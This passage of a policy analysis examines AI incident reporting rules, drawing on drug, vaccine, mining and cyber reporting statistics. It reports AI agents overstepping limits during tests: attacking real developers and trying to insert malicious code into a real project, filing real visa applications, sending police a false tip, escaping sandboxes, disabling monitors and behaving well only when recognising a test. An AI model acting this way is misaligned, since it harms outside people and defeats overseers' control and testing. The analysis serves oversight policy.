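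The drug rule also has a weakness that AI regulators should not copy. The 15 days start when the company "determines" that the information qualifies, which gives a slow or reluctant company some room to delay. For unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions, however, the limit is seven days from when the company first receives the information.

### A British test that reached a real project

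In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that one of its tests had reached the outside world. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and cyber-misuse filters off, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026).

In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's developer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted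 real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and any deception was aimed at people outside Anthropic. The exclusion for evaluations did not affect the result.

The institute cautioned that its test conditions do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. However, iTnews reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, ships without the safety classifiers built into the more widely available Fable 5. Testing it without filters was therefore less artificial than it would have been for most models.

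What the model was told about the test also matters. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it may have mistaken real targets for fake ones. The British institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a report on its test would need to state what it had told the agents about their targets. Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts of that test as well.

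### Who reports when a government runs the test?

SB 53 requires the developer to report. When a government tests a model, the developer may not know what the test found until the government tells it, and California cannot require a British agency to report.

Neither Anthropic nor the institute could have given a full account of the July test. Anthropic knew how it had trained Mythos 5 and could change the model. The institute had set up the network and chosen how to monitor it, and only the institute could see that five of the seven models had not behaved this way. That comparison is valuable because it suggests the test conditions did not fully explain the behaviour.

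Under the drug trial rule, the developer would have to report what an outsider's test reveals about its product. This makes sense for AI too, since the same behaviour could appear wherever customers use the model. But the developer can't explain why a government's test reached the internet. The government body should report that itself, to an office that had no part in the test, so that it isn't reviewing its own mistake.

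The institute was fairly open about the incident. It published its findings, searched around 40,000 earlier test transcripts for similar behaviour, and said it was adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. But a government body could have reasons to keep such an incident quiet, such as embarrassment or national security, so a rule should not rely on voluntary disclosure.

The tester will usually be the first to know that a test has gone wrong, so it should immediately warn the developer and the people affected. Formal reports can come later. The same approach would work when the tester is a private contractor. Anthropic traced all four of its incidents to tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access on. If that partner also works for other developers, a single agency that receives everyone's reports would be better placed to spot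 the link.

Officials have not yet settled these roles. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, leaves the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users to be clarified in future work, and does not list outside testers among these groups.

### What the federal guidance covers

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released guidance on incidents during training and testing. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance is aimed especially at models that are not yet released or have reduced safeguards. The guidance uses "super intelligence" (SI) where most people would write "AI".

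NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. It can occur during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery can qualify even if they involve no hacking, and so can exploiting a gap that a human left by mistake.

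This definition fits tests that affect the outside world much better than SB 53 does. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies it to the Anthropic model that submitted visa forms. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and officials processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, because nobody had told the model to use the live site.

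The word "uninstructed" also accounts for much of what SB 53 excludes. A model that hacks practice servers because researchers asked it to has followed its instructions, so the developer has nothing to report. The result is less clear when researchers only give a model the opportunity to misbehave. A model that switches off a dummy monitor without being told to has acted uninstructed, and the definition has no exception for tests designed to provoke this. The developer could still argue that disabling a dummy compromised no real control.

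The guidance tells companies to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and lists a scoring system as future work. So one company might treat an agent's unauthorised visit to a website as significant, while another might not record it.

The guidance is entirely voluntary, including its advice to notify government. Hoefer reports that it creates channels for companies to tell the three agencies about incidents and near misses. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has been blunter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Six weeks later, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still found companies deciding how, when and what to report.

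California could make federal guidance of this kind binding on some developers, because Cal OES may accept federal standards, including guidance documents, in place of its own reporting rules. A developer that chose to comply through such a document would then break state law if it didn't follow it. The October guidance probably does not qualify by itself, because its definition of a control incident does not cover theft of a model's weights by a human.

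A good definition is also of little use if nobody notices the event. In another case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that started with detection would have saved a few days at most. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from tests may have occurred that summer. The president of METR told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their tests, and the new guidance warns against relying on AI monitoring alone.

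### Would developers test less?

The case for reporting test findings promptly is strongest for models that developers already use internally. A developer may spend months using a model to write code or run experiments before releasing it. No customer, doctor or journalist has seen the model at that stage, so a test result may be the only warning. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

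The main objection to a duty to report is that it would penalise the developers that test most. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. One runs 500 tests and gets 12 alarming results, while the other runs 20 and gets none. Hoefer points out that a candid report is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to people trying to prevent the next incident. If the 12 reports lead to lawsuits and bad headlines, the first developer may decide to run fewer tests next year.

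Several changes would weaken this incentive. Each report could give the total number of tests, so that 12 alarming results out of 500 would not look worse than none out of 20. The law could state, as the drug trial rule does, that a report is not an admission. It could also cover findings by outsiders, so that a developer could not avoid reporting a danger by not testing for it, though the developer might then give fewer outsiders access to its models.

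None of these would fully replace a duty to test. Drug companies report bad results from animal studies partly because they are required to run those studies. A law that required AI developers to report alarming results should therefore also require a minimum set of tests, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, the number and severity of reports would depend as much on how thoroughly each developer had tested its models as on how dangerous they were.

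Reports could also leak dangerous information. A report that explained exactly how a developer got a model to help with a pathogen could be used as instructions. An agency can usually manage with less detail, such as the field, the size of the change, whether the safeguards were on and what the developer has done about it. Officials who needed more could read it at the developer's offices. An attacker could learn from even a short report which equipment models had become good at breaking into, so the need-to-know limit that SB 53 places on internal-use summaries would make sense here too. The drug rule's requirement to notify every doctor in a trial would have to be much narrower for AI.

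### Expected results and surprises

A developer might run a hacking test 10,000 times, and the model might succeed 6,000 times. Reporting each success to a government would be pointless, because the model was doing what researchers had asked.

Drug trials have the same problem. A trial of a heart medicine may count deaths to find out whether the medicine prevents them. The eCFR calls these outcomes "study endpoints", and companies ordinarily report them as the trial's plan sets out. But if a patient in the same trial dies of a severe allergic reaction that the drug seems to have caused, the company has to report that death promptly.

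The same distinction would work for AI. In a hacking test, breaking into a practice server is an endpoint, but breaking into a real one or lying to the researchers about it is not. SB 53's exclusion already follows roughly this logic for deception. But a drug company still has to report its endpoints to the FDA under the plan, whereas an AI developer can reduce an excluded result to a sentence in a quarterly summary, or omit it if it never assessed the model's internal risks.

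A test result can be of an expected kind but still surprisingly large, as with the model that broke into 30 practice servers when its predecessor had broken into 12. The drug rule also covers such cases by requiring companies to report a clinically important increase in the rate of a serious suspected reaction over the rate listed in the trial's plan or in the brochure that tells doctors about known risks.

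An AI version could have developers file a forecast before each round of tests. Suppose the developer expected the new model to break into 12 to 18 of the 50 servers. If the model broke into 30, the developer would have to report it within 15 days. If the developer had forecast 28 to 33, the same result could wait for the next quarterly summary. Most intended results would then need no urgent report, and officials would hear quickly about results that surprised the people who know the model best. A large improvement should count even if the developer has only given the existing model better tools, because a criminal could do the same.

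Chance would produce some false alarms. If the model's true success rate were 30%, it would typically succeed on about 15 of 50 servers, give or take three, so a score of 19 could easily be luck but 30 could not. A developer that ran 40 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would get an average of two false alarms per round. Repeating tests that gave surprising results before reporting them would remove most of these.

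Developers could also avoid reports by making their forecasts very wide. An agency that kept old forecasts would notice if a company always predicted between 5 and 45 servers, and could fairly ask whether the company understood its own models. A bigger problem is that if a developer correctly predicts steady progress, its models could become capable of disabling a power grid without ever exceeding a forecast. The rule would also need fixed levels for the worst capabilities, with a report due the first time any model reached one.

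Neither trigger would catch a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test. Developers could therefore report both how often a model misbehaved and how often it mentioned being tested. If attacks fell from 20% to 5% of runs while mentions of testing rose from 10% to 60%, an official would have good reason to ask how the model behaved in the 40% of runs where it didn't mention testing.

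## What does a high severity threshold do to signal detection?

An agency that receives adverse event reports has to work out whether they indicate a new danger or a coincidence. Some babies get bowel obstructions soon after a vaccine, and some people have heart attacks soon after talking to a chatbot, purely by chance. Analysts therefore compare the number of reports they receive with the number they would expect if the product were harmless. A higher severity threshold gives them fewer reports to use in that comparison.

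### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

A few reports can be enough to reveal a danger. In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By early July 1999, the national Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage caused by one part of the bowel folding into another.

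Analysts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed a baseline to judge whether 15 was a lot. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, New York hospitals admitted 51 of every 100,000 infants with the condition each year before the vaccine went on sale. Infants had since received about 1.5 million doses. One week for each dose adds up to nearly 29,000 years, so at New York's rate about 15 infants would have fallen ill in the week after a dose by chance.

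Of the 15 infants in the reports, 12 had fallen ill within a week of a dose, no more than would be expected by chance.

CDC recommended postponing the vaccine anyway. It knew that VAERS received only some of the cases, so the true number could have been much higher. Trials before licensing had found five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 others, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Two other studies also suggested a higher risk, though neither was large enough to be conclusive. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after a dose was 292 per 100,000 infants a year, and records from a large health provider in northern California gave a similar figure.

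Larger investigations confirmed that the RotaShield vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. In the two weeks after the first dose, infants had 20 to 30 times the normal risk, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The agency estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

Fifteen reports were enough because the analysts also knew the normal rate of the condition, roughly how many doses infants had received, and what to look for. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a later review, notes that the condition was already on the vaccine's package insert and had its own search term in VAERS. A regulator of general-purpose AI models has hardly any of this information. For example, nobody has published a normal rate at which agents falsify their logs.

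A high severity threshold would have hidden the problem. Eight of the 15 infants needed surgery and one lost 18 centimetres of bowel, but all of them recovered, so a system that accepted only deaths would have received no reports. The harm would also never have looked like a mass-casualty event, because vaccinating a million infants would have caused 100 to 200 extra cases, scattered across different families.

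### Comparing products within the reports

Analysts often do not know how many people have used a product, but they can still check whether a particular event makes up an unusually large share of its reports.

Suppose an agency holds 4,000 reports about AI agents, 400 of them about Model A.

| | Agent disabled its monitoring | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 24 | b = 376 | 400 |
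| All other models | c = 72 | d = 3,528 | 3,600 |

Of all the reports, 96 (2.4%) concern disabled monitoring. If Model A were no different from the rest, 2.4% of its 400 reports, or 9.6, would too. The agency has received 24 such reports about Model A. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* defines the expected count for drugs in the same way.

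The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) compares Model A's share with the share for all other models:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (24 / 400) / (72 / 3,600) = 6% / 2% = 3

A common rule counts this as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 25. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses this rule with one further condition. Someone who checks thousands of drug-event combinations will find a few that pass by luck, so *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, corrects for the number of comparisons.

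The ratio can't measure how dangerous a model is. As *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains, the number of people exposed is unknown, so the method can suggest a hypothesis but can't estimate risk or show cause. Unrelated reports also change the ratio. If a news story prompted people to submit 400 more complaints about Model A getting facts wrong, disabled monitoring would fall to 3% of Model A's reports and the ratio to 1.5. The signal would disappear even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

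A high severity threshold leaves the method with very few reports. If one in 100 of these events qualified, the agency would hold about 40 reports, four of them about Model A. Most likely none of the four would be about Model A disabling its monitoring, and the rule requires three. The threshold would also remove most of the ordinary reports, which analysts need for comparison.

### A danger that triples

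With a single type of event, analysts can watch for a rise in the number of reports each year. Suppose AI agents cause an average of 10 warning events a year, such as escapes from a test environment. Then a change, perhaps a new training method, raises the average to 30. Would the agency notice within a year?

If the events happen independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is:

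P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The agency has to choose an alarm level, the number of reports in a year that will prompt it to investigate. If developers report every event and the alarm is set at 16, it will go off in about 5% of ordinary years, when events average 10, and in about 99.8% of years when they average 30.

Now suppose the law has a severity threshold that only one event in 100 meets. The average number of reports rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, and the chance of receiving at least one in a given year rises from about 10% to 26%. Even after the danger tripled, the agency would receive no reports in roughly three years out of four.

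Under-reporting also weakens detection. If the law covers every event but developers report only a random tenth of them, a rise in the average number of events from 10 to 30 raises the average number of reports from 1 to 3. An alarm set at 4 reports would catch that rise about 35% of the time.

| What reaches the agency | Average reports a year, before and after | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm in an ordinary year | Chance of catching the rise within a year |
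|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every event | 10, then 30 | 16 | 5% | 99.8% |
| A random tenth | 1, then 3 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| The one in 100 that meets a severity threshold | 0.1, then 0.3 | 1 | 10% | 26% |

An agency with the high threshold could wait for more data, but it would need 100 years of reports to have as much evidence as full reporting provides in one, and the models would change in that time.

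The example slightly overstates the benefit of full reporting, because real events often share a cause and so arrive in bursts. One faulty sandbox might let out 12 agents in a week, which would take the year's count past 16 without any lasting change in the danger. Grouping events by their underlying flaw would reduce this problem. The example also understates the value of a severity threshold, because a report of a very serious event deserves an investigation even if it isn't evidence of a trend, although the harm has usually happened by then.

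### What an empty register means

A regulator that has received no reports can't conclude that there is no risk. The same is true of surgeons who have tried a new operation many times without a disaster. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple check, often called the **rule of three**. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. After 100 operations without the complication, for example, a surgeon can't rule out a risk of 3%.

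The rule estimates how high the risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If each operation has a risk p of a complication, the chance of n operations without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n.

If reportable events happened three times a year on average, about 5% of years would still have none. An empty register after one year is therefore compatible with a true average of up to three reportable events a year. If only one warning event in 100 is reportable, the empty register is also compatible with an average of up to 300 warning events a year.

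To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophe happens less than once a century, a regulator would need 300 years without one. This assumes that someone reports every qualifying event. If developers reported only one in ten, the 95% upper limit after a year with no reports would be 30 qualifying events a year instead of three.

Harmless events make the rule of three more useful because they supply n, the number of cases observed. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If nobody was injured in 80 cases, and future cases resemble them, the share that injure someone is probably below 3/80, or about 4%. This limit is rough but meaningful, and reports under SB 53 would probably not have provided the figures needed to calculate it.

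### How many events go unreported

Doctors and patients do not report most adverse drug reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of about 4% of 674 episodes over six years.

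VAERS has received reports of a larger share of some severe events than of some mild ones. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, by Miller, McNeil and colleagues, cites earlier estimates that the system received reports of 47% of intussusception cases after the rotavirus vaccine and 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine. For rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the share was below 1%.

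These figures offer some support for a high threshold. Suppose a product causes 100 mild events for every severe one. If people report 1% of the mild events and 68% of the severe ones, the agency will receive about three mild reports for every two severe ones. Excluding mild events would then remove about 60% of its reports, even though 99% of the events are mild.

In practice, the loss would be larger for VAERS. *Factors associated with serious adverse event following immunization*, an analysis of its 2025 data, found that about 90% of the reports were non-serious, even though people are less likely to report minor side effects. Many of these reports will only describe sore arms, but someone has to read them to find the ones that matter.

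Under-reporting is harder to deal with because the share of events that gets reported varies. If developers always reported a tenth of events, a tripling of events would still triple the reports on average. Miller and colleagues estimate, for example, that VAERS received 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after seasonal flu vaccine but 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. They suggest that efforts to encourage reporting during the pandemic may explain the higher share. If the two vaccines had been equally risky, the pandemic vaccine would still have produced nearly six times as many reports per dose. Reports of AI incidents might similarly have risen after the attack on Hugging Face simply because more people were looking.

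Nobody has comparable estimates for frontier AI developers. They hold detailed logs and can be fined for not reporting, so they might report more completely than busy doctors, for whom reporting is voluntary. But they also have more to lose by reporting, and a definition with disputed terms gives them more room to decide that an event does not qualify.

### Do minor events predict major ones?

Counting minor events helps prevent disasters only if the two are connected. Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on workplace safety, made the best-known argument that they are. He analysed about 50,000 incidents and proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents with no injury. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle, and many safety managers concluded that reducing the incidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top.

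The evidence for the ratio itself is weak. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Fred Manuele, a critic of Heinrich, pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation and that Heinrich's original files no longer exist. Manuele also argued that severe accidents often happen without warning from minor ones. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, report that some researchers have found distinct causes for minor and severe accidents, while others have found consistent causes. A study in healthcare found no fixed ratio.

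Data from American mines provide a better test because researchers can follow the same workplaces over time. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) used records from 27,466 mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether one year's incidents predicted a death at the same mine the next year. Larger mines have more incidents of every kind, so the researchers adjusted for hours worked. After that adjustment, each permanently disabling injury raised the probability of a death by 37%, and each near miss raised it by 2%. Less severe injuries, whether or not the worker missed any days, had effects of about 1%, which were not statistically significant.

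On these figures, near misses predicted later deaths better than most injuries did, and about 16 near misses were as predictive as one disabling injury. A regulator could not have determined from severity alone which events to collect.

The causes of the accidents may explain part of this. Handling materials, such as lifting a heavy load, caused 34% of the injuries that led to lost or restricted days, but it was not among the ten most common causes of death. Vehicles and other powered haulage caused 29% of deaths but only 10% of these injuries. A mine could therefore cut its injury rate by a third by teaching workers to lift properly, without reducing their risk of being run over.

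The near misses were also a selected group. Mines must report certain events even if they injure nobody, including unplanned roof falls, gas or dust explosions, and any case in which a worker is trapped for 30 minutes or more. Almost everything on the full list, which Yorio and Moore give, could plainly kill someone. The near misses still matched the deaths imperfectly, since roof falls made up 73% of the near misses but only 9% of the deaths.

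Tracking the wrong minor events can be misleading, as the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows. Contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent record on personal injuries when the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that BP had judged safety by injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. The rate of such injuries is a very poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow with fuel.

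Earlier incidents in the blowdown system and earlier upsets in the same tower during start-up were more relevant warnings. The blowdown system was supposed to contain such an overflow, but it released the fuel on the day of the explosion. The final report of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) covers these earlier events in an appendix.

Defenders of collecting minor events can therefore reply that an event is a warning only if it shares a cause with the later accident. This would exclude many minor AI events. A rise in clumsy translations, for example, is unlikely to predict a cyberattack on a power grid. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already done several of the things such an attack would require. It is still unknown whether events like that predict AI catastrophes.

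### SB 53 and the first annual report

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would cover an accident like the Texas City explosion, if enough of the 180 injuries were serious, but probably none of the earlier incidents in the blowdown system. The threshold does little for detection, because officials would usually hear about an event that large on the news. They might still learn something important from the developer's report, such as that an AI model was involved.

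SB 53's other categories are more sensitive, but most of the warning events that have become public either fall outside them or are disputed cases. Cal OES therefore receives few reports under the law of the events that might reveal a trend.

Gailmard and colleagues make a serious argument for starting with narrow criteria. They worry that broad reporting duties produce poor data, and point out that the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors medical products, started narrow and expanded later. Their examples of events to start with are safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches that pose a clear public or systemic risk. The attack on Hugging Face would fit that description quite well. A rule can be limited to certain kinds of event without requiring 50 casualties before an event is reportable.

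The first public evidence of what has been collected under SB 53 should come from Cal OES's annual report, which is due on 1 January 2027 according to an official list of reports the agency owes the Legislature (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The public may see little else, since the incident reports are confidential. Even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit details that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

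The annual report will cover incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Because the agency doesn't have to review every report from the public, a low total could partly reflect limited staff time. The attack on Hugging Face may not appear unless the agency has changed its mind about whether the attack was reportable.

If a year's total is zero, the true average could still be as high as three reportable incidents a year by the rule of three, even with perfect reporting. A total of two would also leave the average very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one incident every four years to seven a year.

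Because the report must be anonymised, outsiders will not know which model each incident involved, so they could not calculate a proportional reporting ratio. The agency would probably have too few reports to calculate one either.

Even a short report would be more informative if Cal OES stated how many reports it received from developers and from the public, how many it reviewed, and how many it judged to fall outside the definition. If it had received no qualifying reports but 40 about events that narrowly failed to qualify, legislators would learn that the threshold was excluding something. If it had received no reports at all, they would have reason to ask whether developers knew where to send them.

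The first report will have no earlier year to compare with, so it will not be possible to measure a trend until at least January 2028. If Cal OES counted one incident in the first year and three in the second, journalists might report that AI incidents had tripled. But even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be a 31% chance that three or more of the four incidents fell in the second year.

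## What does a broad definition cost?

A broad definition creates work for companies, which have to learn the rule, recognise the events, keep records and write reports, and for the agency that has to read them. But a narrow definition can hide a growing danger. Bommasani et al. and Gailmard et al. both recommend starting with a few severe kinds of event and widening the definition after review.

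### The case for starting narrow

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a narrow definition makes reports consistent and complete. If every developer reports the same few kinds of event, officials can compare the reports and use them to decide which kinds to add to the definition. Gailmard and colleagues say that an agency needs time to work out its procedures and build capacity before the number of reports grows.

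This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Bommasani and colleagues write that overly inclusive criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise", but they don't name a system where this happened or cite a source. They emphasized the point more when they revised their draft after public feedback, but didn't add an example.

Gailmard and colleagues cite two works for the claim that broad criteria overwhelm agencies: Leveson's *The use of safety cases in certification and regulation* and Crumpler and Lewis's *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap*. Judging by their titles, the first is about how companies argue that a system is safe, and the second is about a shortage of security staff. A staff shortage does limit how many reports an agency can read, but neither work appears to study reporting rules that were too broad.

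The paper has better support in *To Err Is Human*, a 2000 American report on medical errors, which recommended mandatory reporting of deaths and serious harm and voluntary reporting for the rest. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative is a weak precedent. It mainly searches insurance claims and health records for signs of harm, so its gradual growth is not evidence that a large number of company reports would have overwhelmed it.

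Both works also mention California's data-breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, so a definition can be widened later. But Bommasani and colleagues also argue that early policy choices are hard to reverse, since companies build their procedures around the first definition and may resist a second. They recommend frequent review, possibly with power for the agency to expand the criteria itself. California started with a narrow definition but without that safeguard, since SB 53's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

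Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that starting with the most severe events could direct scarce resources towards "more speculative harms", although existing harms, such as bias, remain important.

### What the US cyber rule would cost

Some of the most detailed estimates of what a broad reporting duty costs concern the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. The Act will require organisations in fields such as energy, health care and transport to report significant cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

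In its proposed rule, CISA (2024) estimated that 316,244 organisations would have to comply and would file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It put the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. Reporting cannot begin until the rule takes effect, so if all the reports arrived in the last eight of those years, CISA would receive about 26,000 a year.

The total includes follow-up reports and repeat reports from the same organisation, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, so at least a third of the organisations would file no report during the period. They would still have to find out what the rule requires, which CISA expects to be industry's largest cost, followed by keeping records and then reporting.

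These estimates weaken the argument by Bommasani and colleagues that companies bear a cost only when an event occurs. That may be true of writing the report, but under CIRCIA the largest expense comes before any event. A narrower definition of an incident would reduce the second and third costs, since fewer events would need records and reports, but it would reduce the first much less. To lower the first cost, CISA would have to cover fewer organisations or make the rule easier to understand.

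Under the proposed rule's estimate, handling the reports would cost the government $1.2 billion, or about $5,700 per report, including staff and technology. Bommasani and colleagues put the government's cost in the billions, but the total exceeds $2 billion only if industry's costs are included.

That could still be good value. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the rule's cost with an estimate that cybercrime cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024. CISA put the rule's annualised cost at $244.6 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented about $1 in every $1,800 of those losses. But the losses presumably include many crimes that the rule would not cover, and CISA described the benefits but did not quantify them.

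Nobody can check the estimates against experience yet, because CISA's rule has not taken effect. Until it does, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and a later target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US*). The White House received the final version for review on 1 October 2026 and still had it on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The draft is not public, and it is unclear how much CISA has changed the rule, according to Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

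The breadth of the definition has been one of the main complaints. Under the proposal, an organisation would have to report an incident that met any of four tests:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious effect on safety and resilience;
- a significant disruption of operations;
- a significant compromise of a third party.

The incident would count even if it affected nothing that is itself critical infrastructure. A water company that lost its payroll system for a week might have to report the loss, even if its water supply was never interrupted. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that several participants at public meetings in June 2026 said the definition would lead to overreporting and swamp CISA with low-value information. CISA repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria,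 but did not promise to narrow the definition.

CISA's request points to a difference between a broad definition and a vague one. An engineer could apply a broad rule such as "any agent that reaches the internet from a closed test environment" in minutes. SB 53's deception category is narrow, yet a developer could spend days with lawyers and researchers deciding whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Filing 40 short reports under a clear rule might therefore take less work than filing two under a vague one.

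### Breach notices and device reports

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) produced many unnecessary notifications. Since 25 May 2018, organisations have had 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The UK Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 breach reports in roughly the first year, up from about 3,300 the year before.

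That September, a deputy commissioner said the office was taking about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In around a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not have to be reported. Organisations had good reason to be cautious, because they could be fined for failing to report a serious breach but not for reporting a trivial one.

The office later said that only about 17.5% of the cases it had closed required the organisation to take further action, and that fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or an improvement plan. Some of the other organisations had already fixed the problem, but their reports may still be useful to a regulator, for example by showing that 200 organisations made the same mistake. The phone line was also a fairly easy remedy, since a ten-minute call could replace a formal report and its review.

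The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, roughly 75 times the number that CISA might receive under CIRCIA. These reports cover a huge range of products, so their number is a poor forecast for a few dozen frontier models. But it shows that an agency can run a reporting system even when it gets too many reports to study each one closely.

### Finding 100 important reports among 100,000

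Suppose an agency receives 100,000 reports, of which 100 are important. Its screening software catches 90% of the important reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

- Important reports flagged: 100 × 90% = 90
- Unimportant reports flagged: 99,900 × 5% = 4,995
- Total flagged: 90 + 4,995 = 5,085

Only about one flagged report in 57 is important, even though the software seems accurate, because important reports are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. The same thing happened in the earlier example of messages about suicide. The agency also misses 10 important reports.

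The screening still saves a lot of work. If an official needs two hours to read a report and works 1,700 hours a year, reading all 100,000 would take about 118 people, while reading only the flagged ones would take six. The table compares this screening with better software and with a narrower definition that produces only 5,000 reports, 60 of them important.

| Approach | Reports to read | Important reports among them | Staff needed |
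|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 100,000 | 100 | 118 |
| Screen, wrongly flagging 5% | 5,085 | 90 | 6 |
| Screen, wrongly flagging 1% | 1,089 | 90 | 1.3 |
| Use a narrower definition | 5,000 | 60 | 6 |

The figure of 60 is invented, and a well-written definition might do better. But the comparison illustrates that under a narrow definition, companies screen events before officials see any of them. That screening is useful if companies can identify the important events better than the agency can. They know their own systems, which helps, but they also have reasons to leave out embarrassing events.

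The 10 important reports that the software missed are still in the agency's database. If a new danger becomes apparent in March, an analyst can search for it in reports from the previous October. If a narrower definition had meant that companies didn't have to file those reports, the analyst could not search them.

Reading every report would also work less well than the table implies, because an official who has read 999 trivial reports in a row may skim the one that matters. This is the most convincing concern about noise. The risk depends on how many reports each person has to read, so hiring more staff or improving the software would help as much as narrowing the definition.

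### Fewer reports of minor crashes

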